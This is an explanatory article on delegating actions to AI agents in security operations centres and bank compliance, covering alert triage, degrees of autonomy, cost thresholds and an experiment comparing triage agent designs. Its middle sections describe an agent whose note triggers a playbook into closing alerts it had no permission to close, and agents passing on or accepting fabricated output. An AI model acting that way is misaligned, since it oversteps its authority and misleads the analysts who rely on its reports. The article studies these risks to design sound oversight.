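# AI agents in security operations and regulatory compliance: the risks of letting them act

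## Security operations centres, compliance teams and the agents they use

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. A compliance team checks whether the organisation and its customers follow legal rules, investigates apparent breaches, and reports to the authorities where the law requires it. Both teams start from warnings raised by software, and much of their work is determining which warnings matter.

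Both kinds of team now use AI agents for part of this work. An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and carries them out through software tools. Some agents only gather facts and draft text for a person. Others close alerts, disable accounts or prepare official reports. A delegated action is a change that an agent makes to a system, a record or a legal position under authority that someone gave it in advance.

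### An alert, from sensor to response

An "impossible traveller" alert is what SOC staff call it when an account logs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time, such as Hamburg at 9:00 and Singapore at 9:40. Either a thief has the employee's password or there is an innocent explanation, such as a VPN, which disguises a user's location by routing their traffic through another place.

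The data comes from sensors, in this case the login service, which records every attempt. Other sensors include endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on individual laptops and servers, and intrusion detection systems, which inspect network traffic. For *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, the yearly survey by the training organisation SANS Institute, Crowley (2026) asked security staff what triggers a response in their SOC. Endpoint alerts were the most common answer, at 86%, but 77% also named reports from users, so a good deal of detection still depends on people reporting problems.

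The records go into a security information and event management platform, or SIEM. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a government guide for practitioners from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, describes a SIEM as software that collects log data from across a network and analyses it against rules and a baseline of normal activity. This is difficult partly because sources record data differently. One may label an address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and their clocks may run in different time zones. A clock error can make two ordinary logins look as if the user travelled between them impossibly fast. If an organisation forwards logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers (the machines that manage accounts and permissions), the SIEM can also miss suspicious activity on the other two.

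The alert then joins a queue. SOCs commonly divide their analysts into tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three: tier 1 does the first triage, tier 2 investigates and escalates incidents, and tier 3 does forensics and looks for intruders who have not triggered an alert. Alert triage means deciding whether to close an alert or pass it on for fuller investigation. For the Hamburg and Singapore logins, a tier 1 analyst might check whether the employee uses a VPN and whether the second login came from a known device. If the answers are reassuring, the analyst dismisses the alert, which means closing it as harmless, and usually nobody looks at it again.

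If the answers are not reassuring, a tier 2 analyst finds out which files the account opened after the Singapore login and which other accounts the same address tried. The next step is containment, an action meant to stop an attack spreading, such as disabling the account or isolating a machine from the network. Somebody also writes an incident report. The analysts work alongside security engineers, who write the detection rules; red teamers, who attack the organisation's own defences to find weaknesses; and a SOC manager or chief information security officer. Some of these people may work for another company. SOCs have long let people outside the team make the first decision, and Crowley finds that they often pay an outside firm to cover nights and weekends, or to do the first triage and escalate what looks serious.

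Many SOCs receive more alerts than they can investigate. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that an enterprise receives more than 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. Very few of those alerts are attacks. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

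When attacks are rare, even an excellent filter produces mostly false alarms. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, a filter that always recognises the attack and mistakes only 1% of harmless alerts for attacks will pass on the real one and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,999). About 99% of the alerts that reach the analyst are therefore false. Statisticians call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy. Analysts respond by skimming by severity score or writing blanket rules that suppress whole categories of alert, and a careful attacker can hide in what they skip. The most serious argument for using agents is that, realistically, many alerts would otherwise go unread.

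### A compliance case, from rule to report

Compliance work ranges from data protection to workplace safety. One well-documented example is the suspicious activity report, which a financial firm must send to the authorities when it suspects money laundering or a similar crime. *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) manual used by US bank examiners, covers these reports.

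Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a US bank must report transactions that add up to $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve money laundering, aim to evade the Act, or have no apparent lawful purpose. The bank uses monitoring software to check for such transactions. It must separately report cash transactions above $10,000, so launderers split their cash into smaller deposits, and the software searches for this splitting. One filter in the manual picks up repeated cash transactions of about $3,000 that reach some $30,000 within 15 days. A filter that reacts only to daily cash above $10,000 is badly chosen because it misses launderers who keep their deposits below that amount.

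When the 15-day filter flags a customer, an investigator reviews the account history and the bank's file on the customer's identity and business, and perhaps searches news sources. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a market trader depositing the week's takings. The investigator records a conclusion and a recommendation, then passes them to the person or committee that makes the final decision. FFIEC describes the decision to file as "an inherently subjective judgment" and instructs examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process rather than second-guess each outcome.

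If the bank decides to file, it must do so within 30 calendar days of first detecting the grounds for a report, or within 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period starts when a review concludes that the deposits are suspicious, not when the software flags them, so whoever does the review also determines when the legal deadline falls. The report includes a written narrative of what happened and why it looks wrong. The bank must keep the report and its supporting documents for five years, must not tell the customer, and must keep monitoring in case the activity continues.

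A decision not to file can leave a much shorter record. The FFIEC chapter says banks should document such decisions. Later joint guidance from the US credit union regulator and other agencies (NCUA, 2025), however, notes that FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, encourages this documentation but does not require it, and that a short statement is usually enough. The record of a closed case may therefore be only a sentence in a file, much like that of a dismissed alert.

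Compliance teams also struggle with the volume of alerts, but they have less freedom to reduce it by setting their software to raise fewer. Under the examination procedures in FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a bank should not set its volume of alerts and investigations solely to match its existing staff.

### How an agent works, and how a playbook differs

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot disable an account. An agent can, because a surrounding program connects the model to tools. The program runs each tool call the model writes and returns the result to the model.

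The program first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: its instructions, the alert, and a list of available tools with a description of each. Given the impossible-traveller alert, the model might produce a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for the account's login history over the past month. The program runs the search, adds the result to the context, and sends the longer text to the model, which produces its next request. If the history shows the same Singapore address every Tuesday, the next call may look up who owns that address. If the owner is the company's VPN supplier, the final step may be to close the alert with a note. If the history instead shows a new device and a sudden download of the customer database, the next call might disable the account. The loop runs until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches its step limit.

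The agent relies on that accumulating context throughout, so a wrong or missing result early on affects every later step. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM agents security duality* that small compromises can grow this way until a whole run fails. What the agent can do depends on its tools. A model with only search tools can advise, but if it is also given a tool that disables accounts, the same model with the same instructions can lock someone out.

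SOCs let software act long before language models arrived. A security orchestration, automation and response platform, or SOAR, runs playbooks, which are response procedures that people write in advance with steps in a fixed order. A playbook for the same alert might compare the travel speed with a limit, check the address against a list of known VPNs and, if both checks fail, end the session, revoke the credentials and open a ticket. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says a SOAR can automate responses such as quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials. It also warns that a badly configured SOAR may mistake normal behaviour for an incident and disrupt services, and says the technology is usually unsuitable for organisations without an established SIEM and an experienced team.

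So locking an account without human intervention is not new. Playbooks and agents differ in who chooses the steps, and when. Engineers, developers and lawyers can read and debate every branch of a playbook beforehand, and the same inputs lead down the same path each time. They can also review an agent's instructions and tools, but the agent chooses its sequence of steps during the run, and two runs on the same alert may differ. However, an agent can handle an alert for which nobody wrote a playbook, and can use evidence that a fixed rule cannot take into account, such as an email in which the employee mentions a trip to Singapore. Xu and colleagues draw the same contrast with older software agents, which depended on predefined rules and adapted poorly to anything outside them. Teams can also combine the two by using a model for one judgment in a playbook and keeping every other step fixed.

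### What teams delegate now

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account of what SOC staff want from language models. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 25 practitioners in 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers and six managers or security chiefs. Each person brainstormed possible uses, placed them on a grid of impact against feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then had to argue against it. The researchers recorded which statements came from real use and which from imagination.

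The interviews produced 15 uses in six groups: security engineering, detection, incident analysis, incident response, communication and knowledge. Interviewees liked the language tasks. Almost all of them found models helpful for summarising threat intelligence, the large volume of daily news about attackers and their methods, and incident reporting scored high on both impact and feasibility. One engineer was still testing automated report writing when interviewed and later wrote to say it had gone into production.

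Most participants rejected models for the core security decisions of detection and incident analysis. About half could imagine a model that finds anomalies in logs and raises alarms by itself, but they objected that alarms need a predictable method and that a SOC generates far too many logs to feed to a model. Participants were more open to models assisting with triage, as long as a person made the decisions. They often complained that models lacked information about their particular organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted files leaving the building at night look like theft without that context. Nearly everyone proposed a system that retrieves the organisation's own records and puts them in the model's context, but only one participant mentioned using one.

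The analysts disagreed about automated containment. One considered it too risky. Another thought delay was worse, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees was already using a model for parts of incident response, including the triage of impossible-traveller alerts, and argued, as did other chiefs, that they had no choice given the volume of alerts.

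Earlier studies of SOCs are full of complaints about false positives, harmless activity that a tool judges to be an attack. These practitioners worried more about false negatives, real attacks that a model judges harmless and a trusting analyst then dismisses. The same security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A majority wanted models to err towards false positives, which would bring back some of the work the models are meant to remove.

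Thurner and colleagues say that they report perceptions and did not measure what the models can do, and people interested in language models were more likely to volunteer. Models have also improved a great deal since January 2025. The researchers expect complaints about model ability to become outdated sooner than complaints about disorganised data, which seems right. The interviews are good evidence of what SOC staff will accept and what they fear, but weak evidence of how often an agent gets an alert wrong.

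Crowley has the more useful numbers on how widespread the tools are. Of 444 respondents in 2026, 79% used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined SOC workflow. The other 43% used them outside one, typically with individual analysts choosing their own tools. The question covers every kind of AI, including a chat window in an analyst's browser, so the answers are weak evidence of how many SOCs let an agent act.

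A second SANS survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), found that 78% of practitioners' organisations actively used AI for security. Of those users, 7%, or about 5% of everyone surveyed, described their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. Yet 39% listed automated incident response among their uses. Incident investigation was the most common use, at 47%, which seems at odds with the scepticism in the interviews. Attitudes may have shifted, or respondents may often have counted simpler tasks, such as asking a model to explain a log file, as investigation.

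Bromiley also asked which decisions respondents would trust AI to make without human involvement. About 37% were confident in it for alert triage, but only 30% for confirming that a threat is real. This is a little odd, since triage depends on telling real threats from harmless ones. Both surveys rely on self-reporting and have commercial sponsors. SANS Institute (2026) lists Microsoft, Google and other sellers of security products among the sponsors of the AI survey.

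Figures for compliance teams are rougher. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the most common use of AI was process automation, which 79% had taken to the pilot stage or beyond, but that category is much wider than compliance. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the British trade body techUK, describes live deployments in fraud and financial crime work, drawing on cases submitted by member banks and technology suppliers.

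## What changes when a system acts instead of advising

A team that says in a survey that it uses AI for incident response could have an agent that writes a paragraph about the Singapore login for an analyst to read, or one that disables the account. If the login came through the company's own VPN and the agent mistakes it for a thief's, the first agent gives the analyst an inaccurate paragraph, while the second locks an employee out.

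### Outputs and actions

An output is text or data that changes nothing until someone uses it, while an action changes a system, a record or a legal position as soon as the agent's tool call runs. The two can be worded almost identically. For example, "Disable this account" is an output when it appears in an analyst's chat window, and an action when the surrounding program passes it to the login service.

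The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, likewise distinguishes generative AI, which produces content "intended for human use or action", from agentic AI, which can take the action itself. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, sets a stricter test, under which an agent at the advisory level "cannot itself cause a consequential effect". An agent that is told only to recommend but still has access to the tool for disabling accounts fails that test.

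Bad advice also does harm when people follow it, but somebody has a chance to notice the mistake first. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from engineers at ExxonMobil, describes the change from advising to acting as the point where "failures become actions rather than advice".

Repeating a step can also do more harm when a system acts. An agent that writes the same report twice wastes a little time, but *From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can lose track of earlier steps and repeat one, and that encrypting the same data twice could permanently deny access to it.

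An action can also destroy the evidence that would show whether it was right. Once the agent disables the account, the Singapore logins stop, whether they came from a thief or from an employee in a hotel. The end of the logins therefore doesn't show that the agent was right, although it looks a lot like success.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from the model's capability, since developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to proceed). A SOC therefore has to decide both whether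 an agent can touch the payment server and whose approval it needs first.

### Five degrees of delegation

Teams can give an agent more or less authority over the same decision. For the Singapore login, the choices look like this:

| Degree | What the agent does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Writes up the login history, without a verdict | The account stays open |
| Recommend | Advises the analyst to disable the account | The account stays open |
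| Act after approval | Prepares the command and runs it once an analyst agrees | The account stays open |
| Act unless stopped | Announces that it will disable the account in ten minutes | The agent disables the account |
| Act and report | Disables the account at once and leaves a note | The account is already disabled |

The last column matters most. If the analyst is away, a system set to "act after approval" waits, while one set to "act unless stopped" goes ahead as if the analyst had consented. A supplier could truthfully advertise both arrangements as having human oversight.

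*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. In the first, a person approves each action. In the second, an accountable person approves an "envelope" in advance, meaning a class of actions and the limits on them. The agent then works freely inside the envelope, while a supervisor can halt it and later checks a sample of its actions. Ghanem regards this distinction as critical and thinks most disputes about human oversight arise because people mean different kinds.

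The right to halt an agent is useful only if there is time to use it. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to examine a login and the agent waits only ten minutes before acting, the agent will act before the analyst has finished, so "act unless stopped" is in practice "act and report" with a ten-minute delay.

Several published scales rank the autonomy of AI agents, but the same number can mean different things on different scales. On the scale for SOCs in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025), level 2 software waits for an analyst before isolating a critical server, while level 3 software isolates compromised machines by itself, under periodic review. The third level of the scale by Zheng and colleagues includes both agents that wait for approval and agents that act without it, provided that someone can reverse or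 mitigate the action. Feng and colleagues use level 3 for an agent that plans and carries out the work while consulting its user. "Level 3 autonomy" in a sales brochure therefore means very little unless the brochure names the scale.

A single level of autonomy also makes little sense for a whole agent. The same agent might sort alerts without asking anyone, wait for approval before isolating a server, and have no tool for changing detection rules.

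### What makes an action consequential

How much authority it is sensible to give a system depends mainly on four properties of the action: whether someone can undo it, how far it reaches, how quickly it has to happen, and whether it affects outsiders or legal duties.

| Action | Undoing it | Reach | Time available | Outsiders and legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address for an hour | The block expires by itself | One address, perhaps with many users behind it | Seconds to minutes | May shut out a customer |
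| Disable an employee's account | Quick, but lost work stays lost | One person | Minutes | Usually few |
| Isolate a payment server | Quick only with a tested procedure; failed payments remain | Every customer trying to pay | Minutes | Customers and contracts |
| Send a suspicious activity report | The bank can correct it but not unsend it | One customer | Days | A legal duty, and secrecy |

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". This is mostly right, but reversing a command does not always reverse its effects. An administrator can reconnect the payment server in a minute, but that won't bring back the customers who bought elsewhere. Reversibility also depends heavily on the setting. Zheng and colleagues count an agent's change to a code repository as reversible, because the old version remains, but not a command to an industrial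 chemical process.

An action's reach is easy to underestimate when it affects future decisions. Unlike dismissing a single alert, adding a rule to suppress that type of alert affects every later one. For this sort of reason, Ghanem would have people decide whether to retrain a detection model or change the agent's own operating limits.

An agent can repeat one misjudgment across hundreds of accounts before anyone opens the first notification. But when a machine is sending out the customer database, waiting for a person to approve a response lets more data escape. Ghanem argues that requiring approval for each such action would give only the appearance of control, and that organisations would end up removing the requirement. The proposal is to let the agent act at once if the organisation can reverse the action soon enough. For example, an agent may block an address by itself if the block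 expires automatically. It may isolate a production machine by itself only if automatic restoration exists and the team has tested it; otherwise a person must approve.

The advice from the six agencies is more cautious. It limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes its call for human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as when resetting systems or deleting critical records. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for cyber defence, starting with lower-risk uses and widening the agent's authority later. These are sensible defaults, but organisations also have to consider the harm caused by waiting, which can be severe too.

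### Actions that look like outputs

Closing an alert usually ends the investigation, so if the alert was real, the attacker keeps the account. Letting a language model close alerts sounds safe because it looks like labelling, with one field in the software changing from "open" to "closed".

Ranking alerts can have the same effect. Ghanem allows agents to prioritize alerts with full autonomy, on the grounds that this doesn't change the environment. That reasoning holds if the SOC reviews every alert. But if it never gets to nearly half of them, giving an alert a low rank effectively dismisses it, possibly without a record that anyone decided to do so.

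A summary can have the effect of an action when another program acts on it. Suppose an agent has permission only to write notes, and writes "consistent with normal VPN use" on the Singapore alert. If a playbook closes every alert with that phrase in its notes, the agent has closed the alert without permission to do so. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes a hypothetical failure of this kind, in which other agents accept one agent's invented output as true. Abuadbba and colleagues raise the same worry about incident reports, where a fabricated detail could mislead the people restoring systems or notifying those affected.

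These are warnings rather than recorded incidents, but the mechanism is simple enough that a team can check for it by tracing where each output goes next. If a program reads the output, the agent can in effect trigger whatever that program does in response.

### Comparing the costs of acting, asking and waiting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a method for deciding how sure an agent should be before it acts, though for a problem with much lower stakes than security or compliance. LookOut, a Microsoft research program, read a user's emails and estimated the chance that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar without asking. Horvitz had it choose the option with the best expected result, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood. This produces two thresholds. The program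 does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

The same reasoning works for a security alert, with five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the attack is real.
- *I* is the cost of interrupting legitimate work.
- *D* is the loss if the attack is real and nobody does anything.
- *d* is the loss from a real attack while the alert waits for review.
- *c* is the cost of the reviewer's time.

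If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*I*, because the interruption is a loss only when the alert is false. If the alert is left alone, the expected loss is *pD*. If the agent asks a reviewer, it is *pd* + *c*, because the delay gives real attackers time to do damage and every alert takes up the reviewer's time. The calculation assumes that an immediate response stops a real attack completely and that the reviewer is always right, although real reviewers make mistakes.

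With no reviewer available, acting is cheaper than leaving when (1 − *p*)*I* is less than *pD*, which rearranges to

*p* > *I* / (*I* + *D*).

If a needless interruption does as much harm as an attack, the agent should interrupt only when the probability of an attack is at least 50%. That threshold falls to 1% if an attack does 99 times as much harm as the interruption.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied this formula to the choice between escalating an alert and closing it. They treated a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9%. On a public dataset of network traffic, one of their two classifiers missed 27,400 attacks when it escalated only alerts scoring at least 50%. With the 9% threshold and scores corrected to match how often attacks occurred, it missed 77. False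 alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007.

That is a large improvement for little extra work, but it comes from a simulation without analysts, on data where attacks are far more common than in a working SOC. *p* itself becomes the problem when attacks are rare.

#### A laptop and a payment server

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks. Its detector flags 95% of real attacks (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts. On average, it flags 9.5 real attacks and 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless alerts, or 109.4 alerts in total. The chance that a flagged alert is real is 9.5 / 109.4, or about 8.7%.

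In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made a similar calculation for a small site with a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records. In the invented SOC, perfect sensitivity would raise *p* only from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

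Now suppose the detector flags two machines, each with an 8.7% chance of a real attack. One is an ordinary employee's laptop and the other processes the company's payments. The only available response is to isolate the machine. Costs are in dollars, and the last three rows use the rounded 8.7%.

| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption, *I* | 500 | 400,000 |
| Loss if nobody acts, *D* | 50,000 | 600,000 |
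| Loss during review, *d* | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Reviewer's time, *c* | 50 | 50 |
| **Expected cost of acting** | about 457 | about 365,000 |
| **Expected cost of asking** | 485 | 2,660 |
| **Expected cost of leaving** | 4,350 | about 52,000 |

The agent should isolate the laptop at once, even though it will be wrong more than nine times out of ten. It should ask someone before isolating the server. If nobody is available, it should leave the server running, because isolating it on this evidence costs about seven times as much as the expected damage from the attack. The decisions differ only because of the costs, since the evidence and the model are the same in both cases.

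The conclusion for the laptop is less secure than the one for the server. Acting beats asking when *p* exceeds (*I* − *c*) / (*I* + *d*), which is 8.2% for the laptop, barely below the actual 8.7%. If only five of the 10,000 alerts were real, *p* would fall to about 4.5% and asking would be clearly cheaper, at about 277 against 477 for acting. A faster reviewer could also make asking the better choice. For the server, the same formula gives a threshold of 93%. Even the better detector reaches only 49%, and no plausible error in the estimates would justify letting the agent act without asking.

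A smaller action might make acting better than asking, however. Suppose the agent could stop the attack just as well by blocking one outside address, at an interruption cost of $2,000. Acting would then cost about $1,826, less than the $2,660 for asking. Horvitz similarly argued that when a system is unsure, it can be better to do less but do it correctly. LookOut, for example, showed the whole week when it could not work out the day of a meeting.

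A scoring system that blends everything into one number can let high trust offset high risk. Mohsin and colleagues calculate an autonomy score from a task's complexity, its risk and the analysts' trust in the AI, each between 0 and 1. If complexity and risk are both 1 and equally weighted at one half, a trust score of 0.9 gives an autonomy score of 0.9, which they class as fully autonomous. So an agent with a good record on laptops could qualify to disconnect the payment server by itself. In the cost rule, a good record can raise confidence in *p* but leaves *I* at 400,000.

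#### Where the rule needs correcting

The rule treats each alert separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models what happens when unreviewed mistakes feed into later unreviewed actions, as when an agent's wrong note about one login becomes evidence about the next. Without that feedback, the policy with the lowest total cost is to review everything or nothing, depending on whether the expected harm from an unreviewed action is greater or smaller than the cost of a review. With feedback, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when each mistake does little harm. In one illustration, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, the lowest-cost policy is to review about a fifth of actions. That share depends on made-up parameters, but the result is a good reason to keep checking a sample of those laptop isolations.

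The simple formula needs a further correction for irreversible actions. *Metis AI* (2026) draws on work by the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, staying free to decide differently as new information arrives has value. Wiping a laptop destroys that freedom, along with any evidence on the disk, while isolating it mostly preserves both. *Metis AI* concludes that maximising expected value is the wrong approach for such decisions. That seems too strong, since a team can add the value of waiting to *I*. Without that addition, the formula makes permanent actions look better than they are.

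A more basic objection is that some limits should not be weighed against benefits. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's comparison to agents built on language models, checks authorisation separately. If the agent does not know whether it has permission for an external action, it may ask but may not act, even when the comparison favours acting. Legal prohibitions need the same treatment. An agent might email a bank customer to clear up a suspicious deposit because sending a message takes little effort, but the email could reveal a suspicious activity report, which the bank must not disclose to the customer.

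## Closing alerts: how a wrong dismissal hides an attack

The cost comparison needs a value for *p*, the chance that an alert is a real attack. A triage agent has to estimate *p* from evidence it finds by itself, and it closes the alert if *p* looks low enough. Companies already sell agents with this authority. Microsoft markets a Security Alert Triage Agent that classifies alerts and resolves the false alarms on its own, so analysts don't have to sort through the harmless emails that employees report. Microsoft is extending it to some identity and cloud alerts. An executive at the security company Elastic calls the goal "Alert Zero", which SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026) describes as a SOC where only validated threats reach an analyst. In such a SOC, nobody would normally see an attack that the agent had dismissed.

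### From reading an alert to closing it

Suppose a web server rejects a malformed request from an outside address at 14:02, and a detection rule raises an alert. The request may have come from a badly written app or from an attacker guessing the names of hidden pages.

The agent starts by reading the alert, which gives the rule, the address, the server, the time and the text of the request. Sometimes that is enough, because some attack tools put their own name in every request they send.

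Usually the agent also has to search. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave their agents four kinds of search in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. An agent could count alerts over a period, look for spikes and rare combinations, follow an address or user name through the security records, or look up related alerts by rule, machine and time. It had to fill in the details of each search itself, such as which machine to look at and how many minutes to cover.

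Some agents also check how analysts closed earlier alerts. Elastic describes a triage agent that looks up alerts from the same rule over the previous 30 days. If analysts closed 48 of the last 50 as false positives, that is useful evidence, but it also favours an attacker who happens to trigger a noisy rule. And if an analyst closed an earlier attack by mistake, that mistake counts as evidence for closing the next one.

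Next, the agent interprets the results. Hundreds of similar requests within a minute suggest a scan, while one request an hour from the company's own monitoring service does not. An empty result is harder to interpret. It may mean that nothing else happened, or that the agent searched the wrong server, chose too short a period, or looked for logs that the SIEM never received.

The agent then decides whether it has seen enough. If so, it escalates or closes the alert and writes a justification.

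### Why a wrong dismissal is silent

If the agent wrongly escalates the web server alert, an analyst opens it, finds the badly written app and loses perhaps ten minutes. The SOC then has a record of the mistake, and the analysts will complain if it happens often enough. If the agent wrongly dismisses the alert, no analyst is notified, and the team may find out only when a later alert leads back to this one or when stolen data turns up for sale.

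A SOC can therefore measure false alarms from its ordinary work, but it has to search separately for missed attacks. The usual performance figures don't help much. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, an agent that closes every alert dismisses every real attack, yet it is right 99.99% of the time and leaves the analysts with an empty queue.

Checking a sample of closed alerts is sensible, but it can easily miss wrongly dismissed attacks. Suppose 100,000 alerts include ten attacks, and the agent dismisses four of those attacks. If analysts reopen a random 1% of the closed alerts, about a thousand, they have roughly a 4% chance of finding even one of the four. Testing the agent on known attacks is more efficient. The team can stage these attacks or replay old logs in which someone has marked them.

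### Five agent designs on the same alerts

Tsegai and colleagues took the second route, replaying four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which were part of an attack. The agent received the alerts one at a time, could search freely, and had to dismiss or escalate each one.

They compared five common designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The simplest, Direct-Prompt, runs up to three searches and then answers. ReAct runs up to five, using each result to choose the next search. Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote. Self-Refine criticises its own answer and may revise it. Chain-of-Verification writes questions to check its answer, answers them and then reconsiders.

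All five designs did badly. Direct-Prompt, the simplest, missed the fewest attack alerts (40.4%), Self-Consistency missed 54.2%, and Chain-of-Verification missed the most (70.2%). Direct-Prompt also used the least text per alert. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much and missed 67 more attacks.

Most of the attacks left evidence that the designs could find. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one design, but only 32 by all five. A crude rule of escalating every alert that any design escalated would have cut the misses to 26, but it would have produced 143 false alarms and required five investigations per alert. Tsegai and colleagues reviewed the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three patterns in what went wrong.

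#### Treating an empty search as good news

ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

Across the five designs, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after investigations that found nothing, and 211 of those alerts (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an agent that closed alerts at random would have been wrong about as often.

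Further searching often made matters worse. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. This is a correlation, and attacks that leave few traces may be harder to recognise. But on the 120 attack alerts where both ReAct and Direct-Prompt found records, they escalated similar numbers, 79 and 85 respectively. ReAct's main problem seems to have been that it more often found no records, and then treated their absence as a reason to close the alert.

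#### Reviewing its own work

Self-Refine's review step changed the verdict on 95 alerts, correcting 16 wrong verdicts and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 wrong verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong.

The two designs made different kinds of errors. When Self-Refine reviewed its answers, it mostly went wrong by escalating harmless alerts, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65, which an analyst would notice. Chain-of-Verification's errors would go unnoticed because its review made it miss attacks. The number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

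In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had found no new record since its first verdict. It reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, with its earlier reasoning still in the context. Without new evidence, there is no particular reason for the second verdict to be better than the first.

#### Asking no more of a dismissal

Since a dismissal ends the investigation, it should require stronger evidence than an escalation, which a person will check. None of the five designs required this. They made roughly as many searches before dismissing as before escalating, but in four of the five, fewer searches returned records before a dismissal than before an escalation. ReAct averaged 0.92 such searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

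### Separating the investigator, the challenger and the judge

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among three language-model roles. An investigator chooses the searches and gives a verdict, citing its evidence. A challenger sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. A judge weighs both sides and either decides or orders another round of searches, up to three rounds in all.

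A program without a language model runs the searches and writes each result into a log that no role can alter. It records a search that found nothing differently from one that failed. The judge can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity is harmless, or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing the alert.

In one harmless alert, for example, a user's mail account had logged in seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The investigator called it an attack with 95% confidence. The challenger objected that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge agreed with the challenger and closed the alert.

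On the same 1,247 alerts, still with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier designs. This gives analysts more alerts to review, but 18% of the alerts were attacks, so AIDA was escalating about the right number. Only 12 of its 230 escalations were false alarms. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents, or about $330 a day for 3,000 daily alerts.

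False alarms would make up a larger share of escalated alerts in a working SOC, where attacks are much rarer. AIDA wrongly escalated 1.2% of the harmless alerts, a slightly higher rate than that of the filter in the base-rate example, which passed on about 100 false alerts for every real one.

#### What actually reduced the misses

The experiment doesn't show that the argument between the roles helped the system catch attacks. Tsegai and colleagues also ran the investigator alone on 300 of the alerts, including 54 attacks, and it caught 50, as many as the full system. The other roles reduced the false alarms from five to one. On the full set, the judge overruled the investigator 31 times, every time to dismiss a harmless alert. It never caught an attack that the investigator had missed, and it never ordered a second round.

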